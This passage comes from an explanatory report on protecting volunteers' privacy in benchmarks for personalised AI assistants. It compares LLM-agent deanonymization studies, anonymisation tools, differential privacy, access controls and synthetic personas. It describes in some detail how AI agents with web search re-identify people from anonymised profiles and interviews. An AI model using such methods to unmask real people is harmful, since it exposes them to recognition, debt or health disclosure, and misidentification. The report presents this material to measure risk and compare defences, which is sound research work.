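If the consent was as clear as Anthropic says, the company was entitled to publish and didn't break a promise of anonymity. People may reasonably choose to speak in public. But Li points out that the full consent process isn't public, and that some participants may have had a different impression. In the script for the general workforce, the interviewer told people that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". That script was for a different group, so it isn't evidence of what the scientists heard. The line is also literally true, since Anthropic attributed nothing to anyone, but many people would take it to mean that nobody could find out who they were.

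Anthropic's advice to leave out identifying information was also hard for the scientists to follow. The interviewer asked them to describe a recent research project from the initial idea to the final output, which is close to asking them to identify themselves. A participant would have had to refuse this main question to follow the advice. The interviewer's follow-up questions drew out more. Li told Northeastern that people gradually share a lot about themselves in such conversations and "may not fully realize what they have shared".

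Anthropic's reply concerns permission to publish. It doesn't dispute that some of the scientists could be found.

### From forum posts to names

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) carried out larger tests, mostly on people whose identities they already knew. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers had a language model summarise what each person had written, and removed names, links and usernames. They then gave the summary to an AI agent with web search and asked it to identify the person.

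The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 people in the test, a recall of 67%. It made 25 wrong guesses, so its precision, the share of its guesses that were right, was 90%. The agent could decline to guess, which lowers recall but helps keep precision high.

The same approach did less well with other groups:

| People in the test | Correctly identified | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacker News users with a LinkedIn link | 226 of 338 (67%) | 90% |
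| Reddit users in academic forums | 13 of 25 (52%) | 72% |
| Reddit users asking for career advice | 9 of 36 (25%) | 90% |
| Scientists in the Anthropic interviews | 9 of 33 (27%) | 82% |

Lermen and colleagues think the career advice group was harder to identify because many of its members discussed software jobs in general terms, without mentioning employers or projects. The scientists are the only people in the table who were supposed to be anonymous. The researchers selected 33 transcripts in which scientists talked about past research, and believe they identified nine of the scientists, while Li found six. As in Li's study, the researchers judged the matches by hand and nobody could confirm them. Each search in the Hacker News test cost between $1 and $4.

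In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They accepted only high-confidence matches, so that 99% were right. Their method found 45.1% of the people, though a separate analysis in the paper gives 33% for a pool of the same size. At the same accuracy, a version of the older Netflix method found 0.1%. The older method needs lists of matching facts, such as employers and programming languages, and can't make much use of passing remarks.

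A larger pool of accounts protected people less than they might expect. At 90% precision, the method identified 68% of people among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extended this trend in a straight line and predicted 45% among a million accounts. But Rocher and colleagues had found that such forecasts can be badly wrong in either direction, so the 45% figure is only a guess.

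The more someone shares, the easier they are to identify, so a profile that mentions one favourite film is fairly safe but one with a long list is not. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films in more than one forum, treated each person's posts in different forums as if they came from separate accounts, and tried to reconnect them using only the films and the opinions. At 90% precision, they succeeded for 3.1% of people who had mentioned just one film in both places, and for 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

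People also stay recognisable over time. In a further test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later part, separated by a year. Among 10,000 people, they could match about a third to their later comments with 99% precision, even though the topics had changed. Lasting traits such as a profession, a region or an unusual hobby made these people identifiable, and a personalisation profile consists largely of such traits.

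### Would this work on a volunteer's profile?

None of these experiments used PDR-Bench's profiles, and success rates would probably be lower for ordinary volunteers. Scientists publish detailed accounts of their work under their own names, and Li's interviews asked about that work. A supply-chain manager has probably never published anything that describes his neck pain, his daughter and his dog. Li didn't try to identify anyone in the general workforce, who gave 80% of the interviews.

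The Hacker News users were also easy targets because they had openly linked their accounts to their real names, so they had no reason to be careful about what they wrote. Lermen and colleagues say that their edited profiles are much easier to identify than most accounts whose owners want to stay hidden. In most of their tests, every person had a matching account among those searched, but a volunteer with no public presence would have none. Most of the material was in English, while PDR-Bench's volunteers described their lives in Chinese.

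But many people leave at least a few public traces, such as an employer, university and city listed on a networking site, photographs of their pets or a name in published race results. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had an account to find, the method would still find about 9% of those who did, with 90% precision. Most volunteers might be safe while the few with an active public life are not, and volunteers may not know which group they belong to.

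Anyone who already knows a volunteer hardly needs a language model to identify them from a nameless profile. Colleagues of the supply-chain manager would probably recognise him from his job, his travel, his daughter's age and his Alaskan malamute. They are also the people whose opinion matters most to him. An employer or a former spouse might make much more use of the news that a volunteer is in debt than a stranger abroad could.

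Wrong guesses can also harm people who never volunteered. At 90% precision, one in ten of the people named is the wrong person. If someone matched the vet's profile to another vet in Leeds and passed it on, that man could have to explain debts and an illness he has never had. He may find it hard to prove they aren't his without publishing his own records.

The risk of identification will probably grow. A published profile stays the same while the material around it accumulates, as Li notes about scientists whose papers are still under review. Search tools and models also improve, and some will get access to sources now behind paywalls or in private databases. If a team checks a profile and can't identify the person, that shows identification is hard now, but not that it will stay hard.

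### What the reversibility rule means for anonymity

PDR-Bench's reversibility rule required the simulated records to reveal a volunteer's traits, so a reader could use the records to undo later edits to the persona. Suppose the annotators had the exact profile in the invented city, and the team replaced it with the vaguer one for publication. The edited persona would fit about 1,400 people, but a patient reader might recover the exact occupation and home town from the simulated messages, which would bring the number of matches back down to 0.6.

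Liang and colleagues don't say whether they made the persona vaguer before or after the annotators saw it. If they did so before, the records could reveal nothing more exact about the real person than the vaguer persona did. A message about work at an animal clinic would then be one annotator's guess at what "animal health" might mean, and it could even mislead someone trying to identify the volunteer.

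Simulation gives the volunteers one advantage over people who donate their chat histories. Narayanan and Shmatikov could link Netflix customers to IMDb because the same people had rated the same films in both places. Nobody can link a simulated purchase or message to a volunteer's real accounts in this way, because the volunteer never made the purchase or sent the message. The persona remains a risk because it contains the volunteer's actual tastes, family and work.

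The persona-based messages in *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* suggest that some volunteers are easier to single out than others. The message about a student in Suzhou could describe hundreds or thousands of people, while the one about a rented studio in Hangzhou fits fewer. But these messages use only selected facts, and anyone with the full file can combine them with the rest. The study used an archived copy of the Chinese persona files, so later edits to the main repository would not change that copy.

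So the claim that the data is "strictly anonymized" may be true of only some volunteers, even though the profiles contain no names. Under European law, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, and those now include a web search that costs a few dollars.

A direct test would be more informative than the assurance. Lermen and colleagues suggest that researchers check whether AI agents could identify the people in the data before an irreversible release. Liang and colleagues report no such test, although they knew who the volunteers were and could have checked an agent's guesses. At the prices in the Hacker News experiment, searching for all 25 people would cost between $25 and $100, but it would also mean sending their profiles to another AI company. A correct guess would show that a profile needed more editing. Even if every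 search failed, people who know the volunteers might still recognise them.

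## Which protections work, and what do they cost?

A team that wants to do more than remove names can collect fewer details, rewrite them, add random noise, limit who sees them, or leave them on the volunteer's device. Each of these makes the data less useful to somebody, so the right choice depends on what the profile is for.

### Collecting less

Nobody can leak a detail that the team never collected. For each field on a form, the team can ask which of its tasks needs the answer. A marathon plan needs the runner's injuries and free hours, but not their home town or debts. If a task needs a field, a vaguer answer may be enough. In the previous section's invented city, broader categories raised the number of people who fitted the profile from less than one to about 1,400.

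Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *UserToolBench*, a benchmark for assistants that use online tools on a person's behalf, for example to find a hotel. They had a language model turn records of real people's interactions into ten structured profiles, and didn't keep the raw dialogues. They removed or generalised identifying details that the tasks didn't need, and concentrated on habits such as budget, travel style and scheduling. But the profiles still cover education, career and health, so a rule that allows whatever the tasks need can allow a lot of personal information.

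Researchers have some evidence on how much accuracy a model loses when it has less information about a person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model answer survey questions as each person would. They divided the model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later, so a score of 1 would mean that the model matched people's answers as often as they did themselves.

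The model scored 0.85 with the full interview and 0.79 after the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript. With only age, gender, race and political views, it scored 0.71. It scored 0.83 with a bullet-point summary of the interview that kept the facts but dropped the person's own wording, so removing a writing style that someone might recognise lowered the score only slightly.

These results are encouraging but don't show that short profiles are safe. A fifth of an average transcript is still about 1,300 words, which is enough to identify someone. Missing details also matter less when predicting survey answers than when giving advice. If the deleted part of a profile contains someone's planned retirement date, investment advice may be wrong even if the model predicts their politics well. Details can also be too coarse to help. In UXBench Pro, assistants given broad labels such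 as age band and spending level did slightly worse than assistants without them.

Text can be made more or less vague, and *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) tested five levels of strictness in editing it. At each stricter level, language models guessed fewer personal attributes correctly and the text gradually became less useful. The pattern was similar across several commercial models. A team therefore can't expect to find a level that sacrifices no usefulness, but it can measure how much is lost at each level on its own tasks. PDR-Bench's main experiments compare a full persona with no persona, so they don't measure how well a vaguer one would have worked.

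### Rewriting text

Coarsening a form is easy because each answer has its own box. In conversations and interviews, identifying details can appear anywhere. Suppose the vet from Leeds writes, "I've run the surgery on Otley Road since 1994, and my malamute still hates the waiting room." Older anonymisation tools use named entity recognition, which finds names, places, dates and similar items. They would probably delete the road and the year but leave the surgery and the malamute. A language model can rewrite the whole sentence as "I've had the same job for decades, and my dog hates coming to work."

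*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 tools on invented medical appointments, chatbot conversations and meetings. The researchers based the people in these texts on US census records, which let them estimate how many Americans share any combination of details. After each tool edited a text, GPT-4.1 tried to infer the personal details in the original. The researchers counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, or if the other details it recovered gave more than a one-in-five chance of picking the right person from the US population.

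The table gives the share of people re-identified. Its last two rows are for an iterative anonymiser published in 2025. One model infers personal attributes from the text, another rewrites the text to prevent those inferences, and the two steps repeat.

| Method | Details stated plainly | Details written in unusual ways | Details only implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No editing | 100% | 98% | 32% |
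| Average of the 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |
| Presidio (Microsoft, entity recognition) | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure (Microsoft, entity recognition) | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's "PII purifier" instructions | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Iterative anonymiser, given the exact list of attributes | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Iterative anonymiser, given Presidio's general list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

Azure had the lowest average for explicit details among the 12 tools, but it also often deleted harmless words. GPT-4.1 made more precise cuts but used more computing power. The iterative anonymiser did extremely well when given a list of the attributes to hide and poorly without one. Someone editing a real volunteer's messages has no such list, because the identifying detail may be hard to predict, such as a mention of an Alaskan malamute.

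Most of the tools failed to prevent re-identification from implied details. On average, editing lowered the rate only from 32% to 28%. This is a problem for simulated records like PDR-Bench's, because annotators had to make each item point to a trait.

Krčo and colleagues chose people who were easy to single out. Before any editing, the five indirect details in each text gave at least a 90% chance of a correct match. The figures therefore overstate the risk for someone with common details. But a long profile usually contains far more than five details. When a text contained nine plainly stated indirect details and no direct identifiers, the re-identification rate after Presidio's editing reached 60%.

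The choice of tool also depends on the language. On a smaller set of texts with plainly stated details, Presidio left 48% of people re-identifiable in English and 86% in Chinese, the language of PDR-Bench's original profiles. GPT-4.1 left 24% in both. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) extended the test to Malaysia, where the best method for Malaysian English was Anthropic's Haiku model with the same purifier instructions. It left 23% re-identifiable on average across plain and unusual wording, and scored 0.94 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the edited wording matches the original. BLEU doesn't measure whether the edited text is still useful for giving advice.

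### What happens when the attacker can search the web?

RAT-Bench estimates how many people fit the remaining details but doesn't search for them. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tests defences against such searches. The researchers took the method Li had used to match six scientists to the Anthropic interviews, ran it on all 1,250 interviews, and kept the 53 for which they could verify the evidence for a match. They edited these transcripts in several ways and had three AI agents with web search try to identify the speakers.

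Their own method, AURA, works in three steps. First, a model with web search looks for details that could identify this speaker and adds them to a standard list of eight attributes, such as age and occupation. Next, models repeatedly guess the listed attributes and rewrite the text until the guesses fail, and AURA compares the result with the original to find the passages that had to change. Finally, a model writes several replacements for those passages alone, and AURA chooses the version that reveals least. If two versions reveal equally little, it chooses the one that keeps more useful content.

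To measure usefulness, the researchers paired facts about each speaker with facts about what the speaker had said, and a judge model checked how many of the 4,758 pairs could still be recovered.

| Method | Speakers identified out of 53 (lowest and highest of three agents) | Information kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
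| Iterative anonymiser | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with added attributes (three versions) | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

Asking a chatbot once to anonymise a transcript is not enough. Detailed instructions made the speakers easier to find than brief ones did, perhaps because they also listed what to preserve. AURA beat the iterative anonymiser on both measures. Most of its extra privacy came from the first step. With only the eight standard attributes, AURA's versions left 3 to 14 people identifiable.

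The main comparison doesn't include unedited transcripts, so some of the failures may be due to the agents rather than the editing. The sample is also small, and a better agent may find people these three missed. Li and colleagues make no formal guarantee and advise teams to tell participants about the remaining risk.

The average share of information kept understates the loss for personalisation. With the eight standard attributes and GPT-4.1, AURA kept 95% of the facts about what people had said but only 75% of the facts about who they were. That works well for a study of opinions about AI, but a benchmark for personalised advice needs the facts about who people are. Rewriting can also introduce errors. People who compared 122 rewritten passages with the originals judged 87% of the rewrites faithful. If an edited profile turns a teenage son into a toddler, the benchmark will reward advice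 suited to a toddler.

People using an assistant can apply the same idea by having a model reword a question before they ask it. Dash and colleagues tested this with 36 personal questions. GPT-4o judged 94% to 100% of the reworded versions less revealing, and the researchers found that 87% to 91% still led to useful answers.

A model has to read the original text to rewrite it, so a team that uses a commercial model sends the unprotected text to another company. AURA's rewriting also works with open models that a team could run on its own computers, and these preserved slightly more of the information in the text than GPT-4.1 did. But the search for identifying details still needs the web.

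### Adding noise

None of these editing tools can promise that a cleverer attacker will fail. Differential privacy can make a promise of that kind, because it limits how much any one person's data can affect what a team publishes. Let M be a procedure that turns a dataset into a published result and includes some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set of possible results S,

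Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Swapping one volunteer's record for anybody else's may change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 0, the volunteers' data has no effect on the result, so privacy is perfect but the result contains no information about them. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7. In that case, a neighbour who initially thinks the vet is equally likely to earn $30,000 or $90,000 can be at most 73% sure of either after seeing the published result, even if they know everyone else's income.

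The usual way to achieve this for an average is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its scale, b, is also the average size of the error it adds. The right scale depends on Δ, the most that one person could change the true answer:

b = Δ / ε

Suppose a team wants to publish its volunteers' mean income. It first treats any income above $100,000 as $100,000, because otherwise one billionaire could move the mean by any amount. With n volunteers, replacing one person's income can then move the mean by at most $100,000/n. For ε = 1, the noise is as follows:

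| Number of people | Most that one person can change the mean | Noise scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,500 | $40 | $40 |
| 25 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

With 2,500 people, the noise hardly matters. With 25, the number in PDR-Bench, it shifts the published mean by $4,000 on average and by more than $12,000 one time in twenty. With a single record, the error exceeds $69,000 half the time, so a vet who earns $60,000 could easily appear to earn $150,000 or to lose money.

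Publishing more statistics weakens privacy, because their ε values add up. If the team publishes 15 such averages and wants the total to stay at 1, each gets an ε of 1/15 and its noise grows fifteenfold, to $600 for 2,500 people and $60,000 for 25. The cap also makes the mean too low whenever somebody earns more than $100,000.

Differential privacy suits statistics about many people, but it can't be used to publish one person's profile in a usable form. Better engineering wouldn't change this, because the definition requires the result to look much the same whoever the volunteer is, and a profile is useful for personalisation only if it would look different for someone else.

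Li and colleagues tested a method that replaces words in a text at random, with a separate ε for each word. At ε = 10, the agents identified nobody, but the judge model recovered none of the information. At ε = 140, the judge recovered 59% and the agents identified between 4 and 10 people. Both results are worse than AURA's. The privacy guarantee is also meaningless at that level, since e^140 has 61 digits.

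Developers can also add noise during training to limit what a model can learn from any one person's data. This prevents some of the harm that unlearning is meant to repair. But Krčo and colleagues note that training with noise often makes the model much less useful.

### Limiting who sees the data

A team can keep profiles detailed if it controls who reads them. In the simplest arrangement, researchers apply, explain their project and sign an agreement not to identify anyone or pass the data on. A stricter arrangement keeps the records on a secure server, where approved researchers run their analysis and staff check the results before releasing them. This prevents casual copying, but it costs money and makes it hard to use outside AI services on the data.

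The interviews by Park and colleagues show why a team might want such controls. An AI interviewer that spoke aloud asked people to tell their life stories, including their childhoods, families and relationships. The transcripts average about 6,500 words. The researchers replaced names with pseudonyms, but told participants that "achieving complete anonymity remains challenging" and that future models might infer more from the interviews than current ones can. They spent over six months working on consent with their university's ethics board.

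The 2024 version of the paper describes plans for two kinds of access to the simulated people built from the interviews. Anyone could see combined answers to fixed questions. Researchers who passed a review could also ask individual simulations new questions, under agreements that banned commercial use and allowed audits. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that the simulations would not be open to the public and that applicants would have to give strict assurances.

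A 2026 revision describes what is available now:

| Material | Access |
| --- | --- |
| Code, survey questions and combined results | Open to everyone |
| Each participant's de-identified survey answers and demographic details, and the simulations' answers | Academic researchers, through an application process |
| The interviews, and the simulations built from them | Not released publicly |

This division seems sensible because other academics can check how closely the simulated answers match the real ones without reading anybody's life story. The team also knows who has received data, so it has a realistic chance of acting on withdrawals, which it has promised to do as best it can for 25 years. The terms of consent limit even the team itself to using the data for academic research, although three of the researchers have since founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour.

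Data with restricted access can still reach outside companies. The simulations ran on GPT-4o and later on Claude Opus 5.5, with the interviews included in the prompts. Dash and colleagues kept their donated ChatGPT histories on secure servers and promised to delete them within three years of the study's end, but they used GPT-4o to label the memories, through an education account that restricts training on the data.

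SocialPersona, the benchmark built from social media posts, has a simpler system in which researchers write to Zhang and colleagues for anything beyond the public sample. The team forbids using the data to identify, monitor or target anyone. The public sample also replaces photographs with captions, a useful protection that removes faces and front doors but keeps much of the information about people's interests. When GPT-4o-mini was given captions as well as text, its score for detecting which areas of life interested a person rose from 0.50 to 0.74 out of 1.

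The effectiveness of access controls is hard to judge because nobody has measured them in the way that researchers have measured anonymisation tools. An agreement deters honest researchers from misusing the data and gives the team a remedy against dishonest ones if it finds out, but it can't prevent theft, as the breach at Mercor showed.

### Tests that the host scores

Another option is to keep the test secret. Developers submit their system to a host, which runs it on hidden material and returns only a score. Machine-learning competitions often work this way, mainly to stop developers from training on the answers. The host should limit the number of submissions and publish only averages, because many detailed scores could reveal what is in the test.

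Keeping the profile private is harder with personalised assistants, which need it to answer. If the host can run the system on its own computers, the profile stays there. If the system is a commercial service, the host must send the profile to the company that runs it. The host can still hide the scoring criteria to protect the test, but this doesn't protect the volunteer.

UserToolBench tests whether a model can work out a person's preferences from earlier conversations without seeing their written profile. Yin and colleagues describe it as "profile-hidden", but it serves a different purpose from a hidden test, since the conversations reveal the same preferences by design.

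### Keeping data on the volunteer's device

A team avoids most of these problems if the profile stays on its owner's computer. *Recursive Question Understanding for Complex Question Answering over Heterogeneous Personal Data* (Christmann and Weikum, 2025) presents ReQAP, a system small enough to run on a person's own computer and answer questions about their records. This is the design mentioned earlier, in which volunteers send back only their questions and ratings.

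One of their example questions is "How often did I eat Italian food after playing football?" The answer may be scattered across a fitness tracker, a calendar, emails and social media posts. ReQAP breaks the question into smaller steps:

1. Find every record of playing football, and merge records that describe the same match.
2. Find records of meals, and use a small language model to work out the cuisine, for instance from an email that mentions a pizza oven.
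3. Keep the Italian meals that followed a match, and count them.

Ordinary software does the counting, so the language model doesn't have to read thousands of records at once. The user can also see which records led to the answer.

Christmann and Weikum first tested ReQAP on questions about invented people, each with about 40,000 records. ReQAP answered 38.0% correctly with a one-billion-parameter model, which is small enough for a personal device, and 38.6% with GPT-4o planning the steps. Keeping everything local therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, although both versions got most questions wrong. The more common approach, giving GPT-4o the retrieved records and asking it to answer directly, scored only 14.9%. If the question isn't private, a user can have a large online model plan the steps without showing it any records.

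Twenty undergraduates then tried ReQAP on data exported from services such as Apple, Netflix and Spotify. The software ran offline, so it couldn't send anything out. Each student wrote 100 questions and chose 20 that their data could answer. They judged about 28% of the answers fully correct and 41% almost correct, though the 41% probably includes the 28%. ReQAP did better on questions adapted from the benchmark, getting 45% correct. But 94% of the students' own questions matched a benchmark question in logical structure, which suggests that the invented benchmark was fairly realistic.

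The researchers decided against collecting real users' data for their benchmark because co-workers with background knowledge might recognise people even after anonymisation. Their approach instead requires volunteers to have a suitable computer and some patience, and the exported files put years of private information in one folder on a laptop. The questions can also reveal private information, so students could delete any question or replace names in it.

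Local testing also works only for systems that can run on the volunteer's device. Volunteers can't install a commercial research service on their laptops, and a deep research agent has to search the web, where its search terms may reveal part of the profile. PDR-Bench couldn't have compared its ten systems locally.

### How open should a benchmark be?

The case for open data is that outsiders can find researchers' mistakes. They can also ask questions the original team never thought of, as the researchers who altered facts in PDR-Bench's personas did. If outsiders have to apply for access, the team can decide which of its critics see the data. Applications can also be slow, and they may go to one author's email address, which may stop working when that person changes jobs. Rules that admit only academics shut out journalists and independent researchers. Outside checks are more important for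 Park's study because some of the team have an interest in a simulation company, yet outsiders can't freely rerun the simulations from the interviews.

One argument for restricting access to a dataset is that a team can open it later but can't undo a public release. The volunteers also carry the risk of a release, while other people get most of the benefit. Keeping test questions private can also improve a benchmark, because developers may train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates their scores.

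A team can resolve much of this disagreement by asking what each check requires. PDR-Bench published all its scores, so readers can see without any personal data that some systems didn't score higher when given more user information. Code, consent forms, scoring instructions and results can nearly always be public. Deciding whether GPT-5 chose sensible criteria for a particular person does require that person's profile, but a few approved researchers could do it on everyone's behalf. Restricted access seems the better default for profiles that include illnesses and debts. Open release is reasonable if the volunteer has approved the edited text and a serious attempt to identify them has failed.

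| Use | Most suitable protection | What it costs | Remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing averages about volunteers | Differential privacy | Some accuracy; needs hundreds or thousands of people | Small if ε is low |
| Publishing individual profiles openly | Fewer and vaguer fields, repeated rewriting, then a trial attack with web search | Details that make advice personal | Acquaintances and better search tools may still identify people |
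| Sharing interviews or chat histories with researchers | Agreements and a secure server | Money, delay and fewer outside checks | Misuse by approved users, or theft |
| Comparing systems the host can run itself | Hidden test scored by the host | Outsiders can't inspect the test | The host still holds the profiles |
| Comparing commercial services | Only the fields each task needs, and accounts with short data retention | A less realistic test | Companies receive the profiles |
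| Testing a small assistant on real records | Processing on the volunteer's device | Researchers can't check or share the records | Questions and ratings may reveal something |
| Training a model | Fewer fields and rewriting beforehand; noise during training if the dataset is large | A less capable or less personal model | Without noise in training, the model may memorise what remains |

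## Can invented people replace volunteers?

A synthetic profile describes a person who doesn't exist, so there is nobody to identify and nobody who might want to withdraw. Developers often use such profiles to test personalised assistants. Balepur and colleagues found that only two of 31 papers on personalisation at a major language-technology conference in 2025 included studies with real users.

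### How PersonaLens makes a person

*PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for assistants that do everyday tasks such as booking a restaurant. Its researchers built and used 1,500 profiles in five steps:

1. They drew basic attributes, such as age, gender, education, religion and country, from PRISM, a study of 1,500 real people's preferences about AI.
2. Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model, read these attributes and wrote preferences in up to 20 areas, such as food, films and travel. It chose some from lists and made up others, such as favourite songs.
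3. The same model wrote a summary of conversations that the person might have had with an assistant in the past.
4. The researchers read 100 profiles for consistency and had a model look for contradictions. It flagged 11 profiles, but they judged all 11 plausible and changed nothing.
5. Claude played the user. It received the profile, one of 111 tasks and a situation, such as a place and time of day, and talked to the assistant under test. A judge model then scored the assistant's personalisation from 1 to 4.

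One published profile describes a Canadian man aged 35 to 44 who works full time and didn't finish secondary school. He likes action films and comedies, Tom Hanks, Margot Robbie and late shows at weekends. He first asked the assistant about new releases, and later about cheap tickets and foreign films. These details are plausible, but few seem particular to him. The profile omits his occupation and income, so it would be of little use for testing whether an assistant serves different professions equally well.

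To check that no preference dominated, the researchers measured evenness:

E = −Σ p_i ln p_i / ln n

where n is the number of options and p_i is the share of choices that went to option i. If half the invented travellers prefer a window seat and half an aisle seat, E is 1. If 90% prefer the window, E is about 0.47. Zhao and colleagues report balanced preferences in most areas. But this measure pools all the profiles, so it can't detect stereotypes. If every pensioner liked classical music and an equal number of students all liked hip-hop, E would still be 1.

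In tests with 50 of the profiles, most assistants scored about 2 out of 4. On tasks in a single area, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 2.13 without information about the user, 2.16 with the demographic details and 2.59 with the summaries of past conversations. The researchers conclude that an assistant should rely more on past conversations than on fixed facts about a user. They may be right, but a model wrote those summaries from the same preferences that the judge used for scoring, so the assistant had nearly the same information as the judge.

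### Other invented people

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaBench*, invented communities of people because they knew of no public collection of private documents to test on. They warn that a model asked to fill in blank profiles often produces near-duplicates. To avoid this, they started from random names and one-sentence descriptions, such as a historian who studies war crimes. GPT-4o then connected the characters as relatives, friends or colleagues and wrote their messages and purchase records. The test covers 15 characters.

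*LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 personas that a model wrote from detailed personality descriptions, and the simulated user also rates how likeable each reply is. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests phone assistants on four roles: Researcher, Developer, Student and Grandma.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has only one invented person, Jordan Avery, but gives Jordan 3,051 past activities across 26 apps. An advantage of inventing a person is that the researchers know the right answers. If Jordan asks for a table at "my usual restaurant", for example, the assistant can find the restaurant in the history but not the number of guests, so it should ask. Claude Opus 5 carried out 92% of the required actions but got everything right in only 48% of tasks, partly because it asked for less than half of the details that only Jordan could supply.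 To make the answers clear, human experts revised Jordan's history wherever the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed, so it is tidier than real histories.

### The case for inventing people

Researchers can publish an invented person's rare illness, large debts and Alaskan malamute on a public website without making vague the details that make advice personal. They can also change a fact without attributing a false statement to a real person, and invent the kinds of people they failed to recruit, such as a night-shift cleaner or an 85-year-old widower.

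The first of these advantages is not quite complete, because PersonaLens seems to base each profile on one real PRISM participant. PRISM is already public, so the profiles reveal little new about these people. But someone who recognised a participant from their combination of age, religion and country might mistake the invented tastes for that person's own.

Drawing attributes from population statistics avoids this. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes a generator based on census data that produces realistic combinations of age, occupation and income without copying anyone. A language model then fills in the rest of each person's life. The paper presents the result as statistically representative of the real population, but this can be true only of the attributes that came from the census, such as the proportion of low-paid workers, and not of the details the model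 added about how those workers live.

### A model's idea of a pensioner

Suppose a model writes user profiles in which every pensioner has a garden and fears technology. An assistant that explains everything in very simple steps would do well in a test based on those profiles, but would patronise a retired programmer. The test is especially likely to miss this problem if the assistant shares the stereotype of the model that wrote the profiles. In PersonaLens, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the preferences, played the users and was also one of the assistants tested.

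Zhao and colleagues instructed the model to avoid stereotypes when writing the PersonaLens profiles, but they acknowledge that the profiles may still contain cultural and socioeconomic biases. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reports such biases in profiles that models wrote by adding details such as gender and occupation to the results of personality tests. When the results showed extreme psychoticism, a trait associated with hostility and impulsiveness, several models made far more of the invented people LGBTQ+ or non-binary.

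*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated answers with those of real people in two large surveys. Four models were given respondents' demographic details and answered as those people. On American social attitudes, the models at best matched a simple lookup table. On values across countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a statistical baseline that had learned from the data. The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. For example, if 60% of older people and 40% of younger people held some view, a model might make it nearly universal among the old and rare among the young.

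The study covers only people simulated from demographics. Richer information helps, as Park and colleagues found with two-hour interviews, but those interviews came from volunteers.

Asking a model for personas that break stereotypes can partly offset its tendency to write stereotyped ones. For *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a model wrote 72 personas, some typical of their occupation, some neutral and some deliberately atypical. An assistant that does well only with the typical ones is probably relying on the job title. However, what counts as typical still depends on the model that wrote the personas.

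### A synthetic test and 21 real users

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, by Balepur and colleagues, tested a research assistant called MyScholarQA on synthetic users and then on real ones. MyScholarQA infers a profile from papers that a researcher has picked. It then suggests ways to tailor a report, such as adding a section on a particular method, and writes the report.

Each synthetic user was a set of papers by a real computer scientist who had no part in the study. The team paired these sets with research questions close to, somewhat related to or far from the author's field, which gave 291 test cases. A judge model did much of the scoring. In the best version of MyScholarQA, 97% of profile statements were consistent with the papers they cited. MyScholarQA's reports beat those of five other systems on three of five measures, although one of those systems answered only ten questions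 because of its cost.

The judge also chose personalised suggestions over generic ones more than 90% of the time, while five students who had tried an early version liked the two kinds about equally. The comparison isn't exact because the versions differed, but it suggests that the judge gave more weight to a visible link to the profile than to usefulness.

The main study involved 21 computer scientists in North America, Europe and Asia, from master's students to researchers in industry. Nineteen already used OpenAI's deep research tool. Each brought five papers and three questions of their own to a 90-minute session. They thought aloud while they corrected their profile, chose among the suggestions and rated the reports. One researcher went through their 1,044 judgements and sorted the complaints by type, and a second checked 60 of them and agreed with 90%. These were the nine most common:

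| Part of the system | What users disliked | Share of complaints about that part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profile | Wrong terms or details for the person's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Something true of a few papers applied to all the person's work | 17.9% |
| Profile | A habit of the whole field presented as personal | 12.8% |
| Profile | A false contrast, such as "You are X, not Y" | 12.2% |
| Suggestions | Too narrow | 43.8% |
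| Suggestions | Too far from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| Report | Wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| Report | Part of a chosen suggestion ignored | 22.8% |

The synthetic test had missed all nine, but its measures weren't designed to detect them. So the team ran a fairer test. They described each type of flaw to four judge models, gave them six examples and asked whether the user would be satisfied with a given output. For every output that a user had disliked, the test included two that the same user had liked, so a judge could be right two-thirds of the time by always answering "satisfied". No judge did significantly better than that. Giving fewer examples or leaving out the descriptions didn't help.

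Any judge that knows only the user's papers might miss some complaints. Users rejected some statements in their profiles that were true but unimportant to them, and turned down some suggestions because they doubted the system could carry them out.

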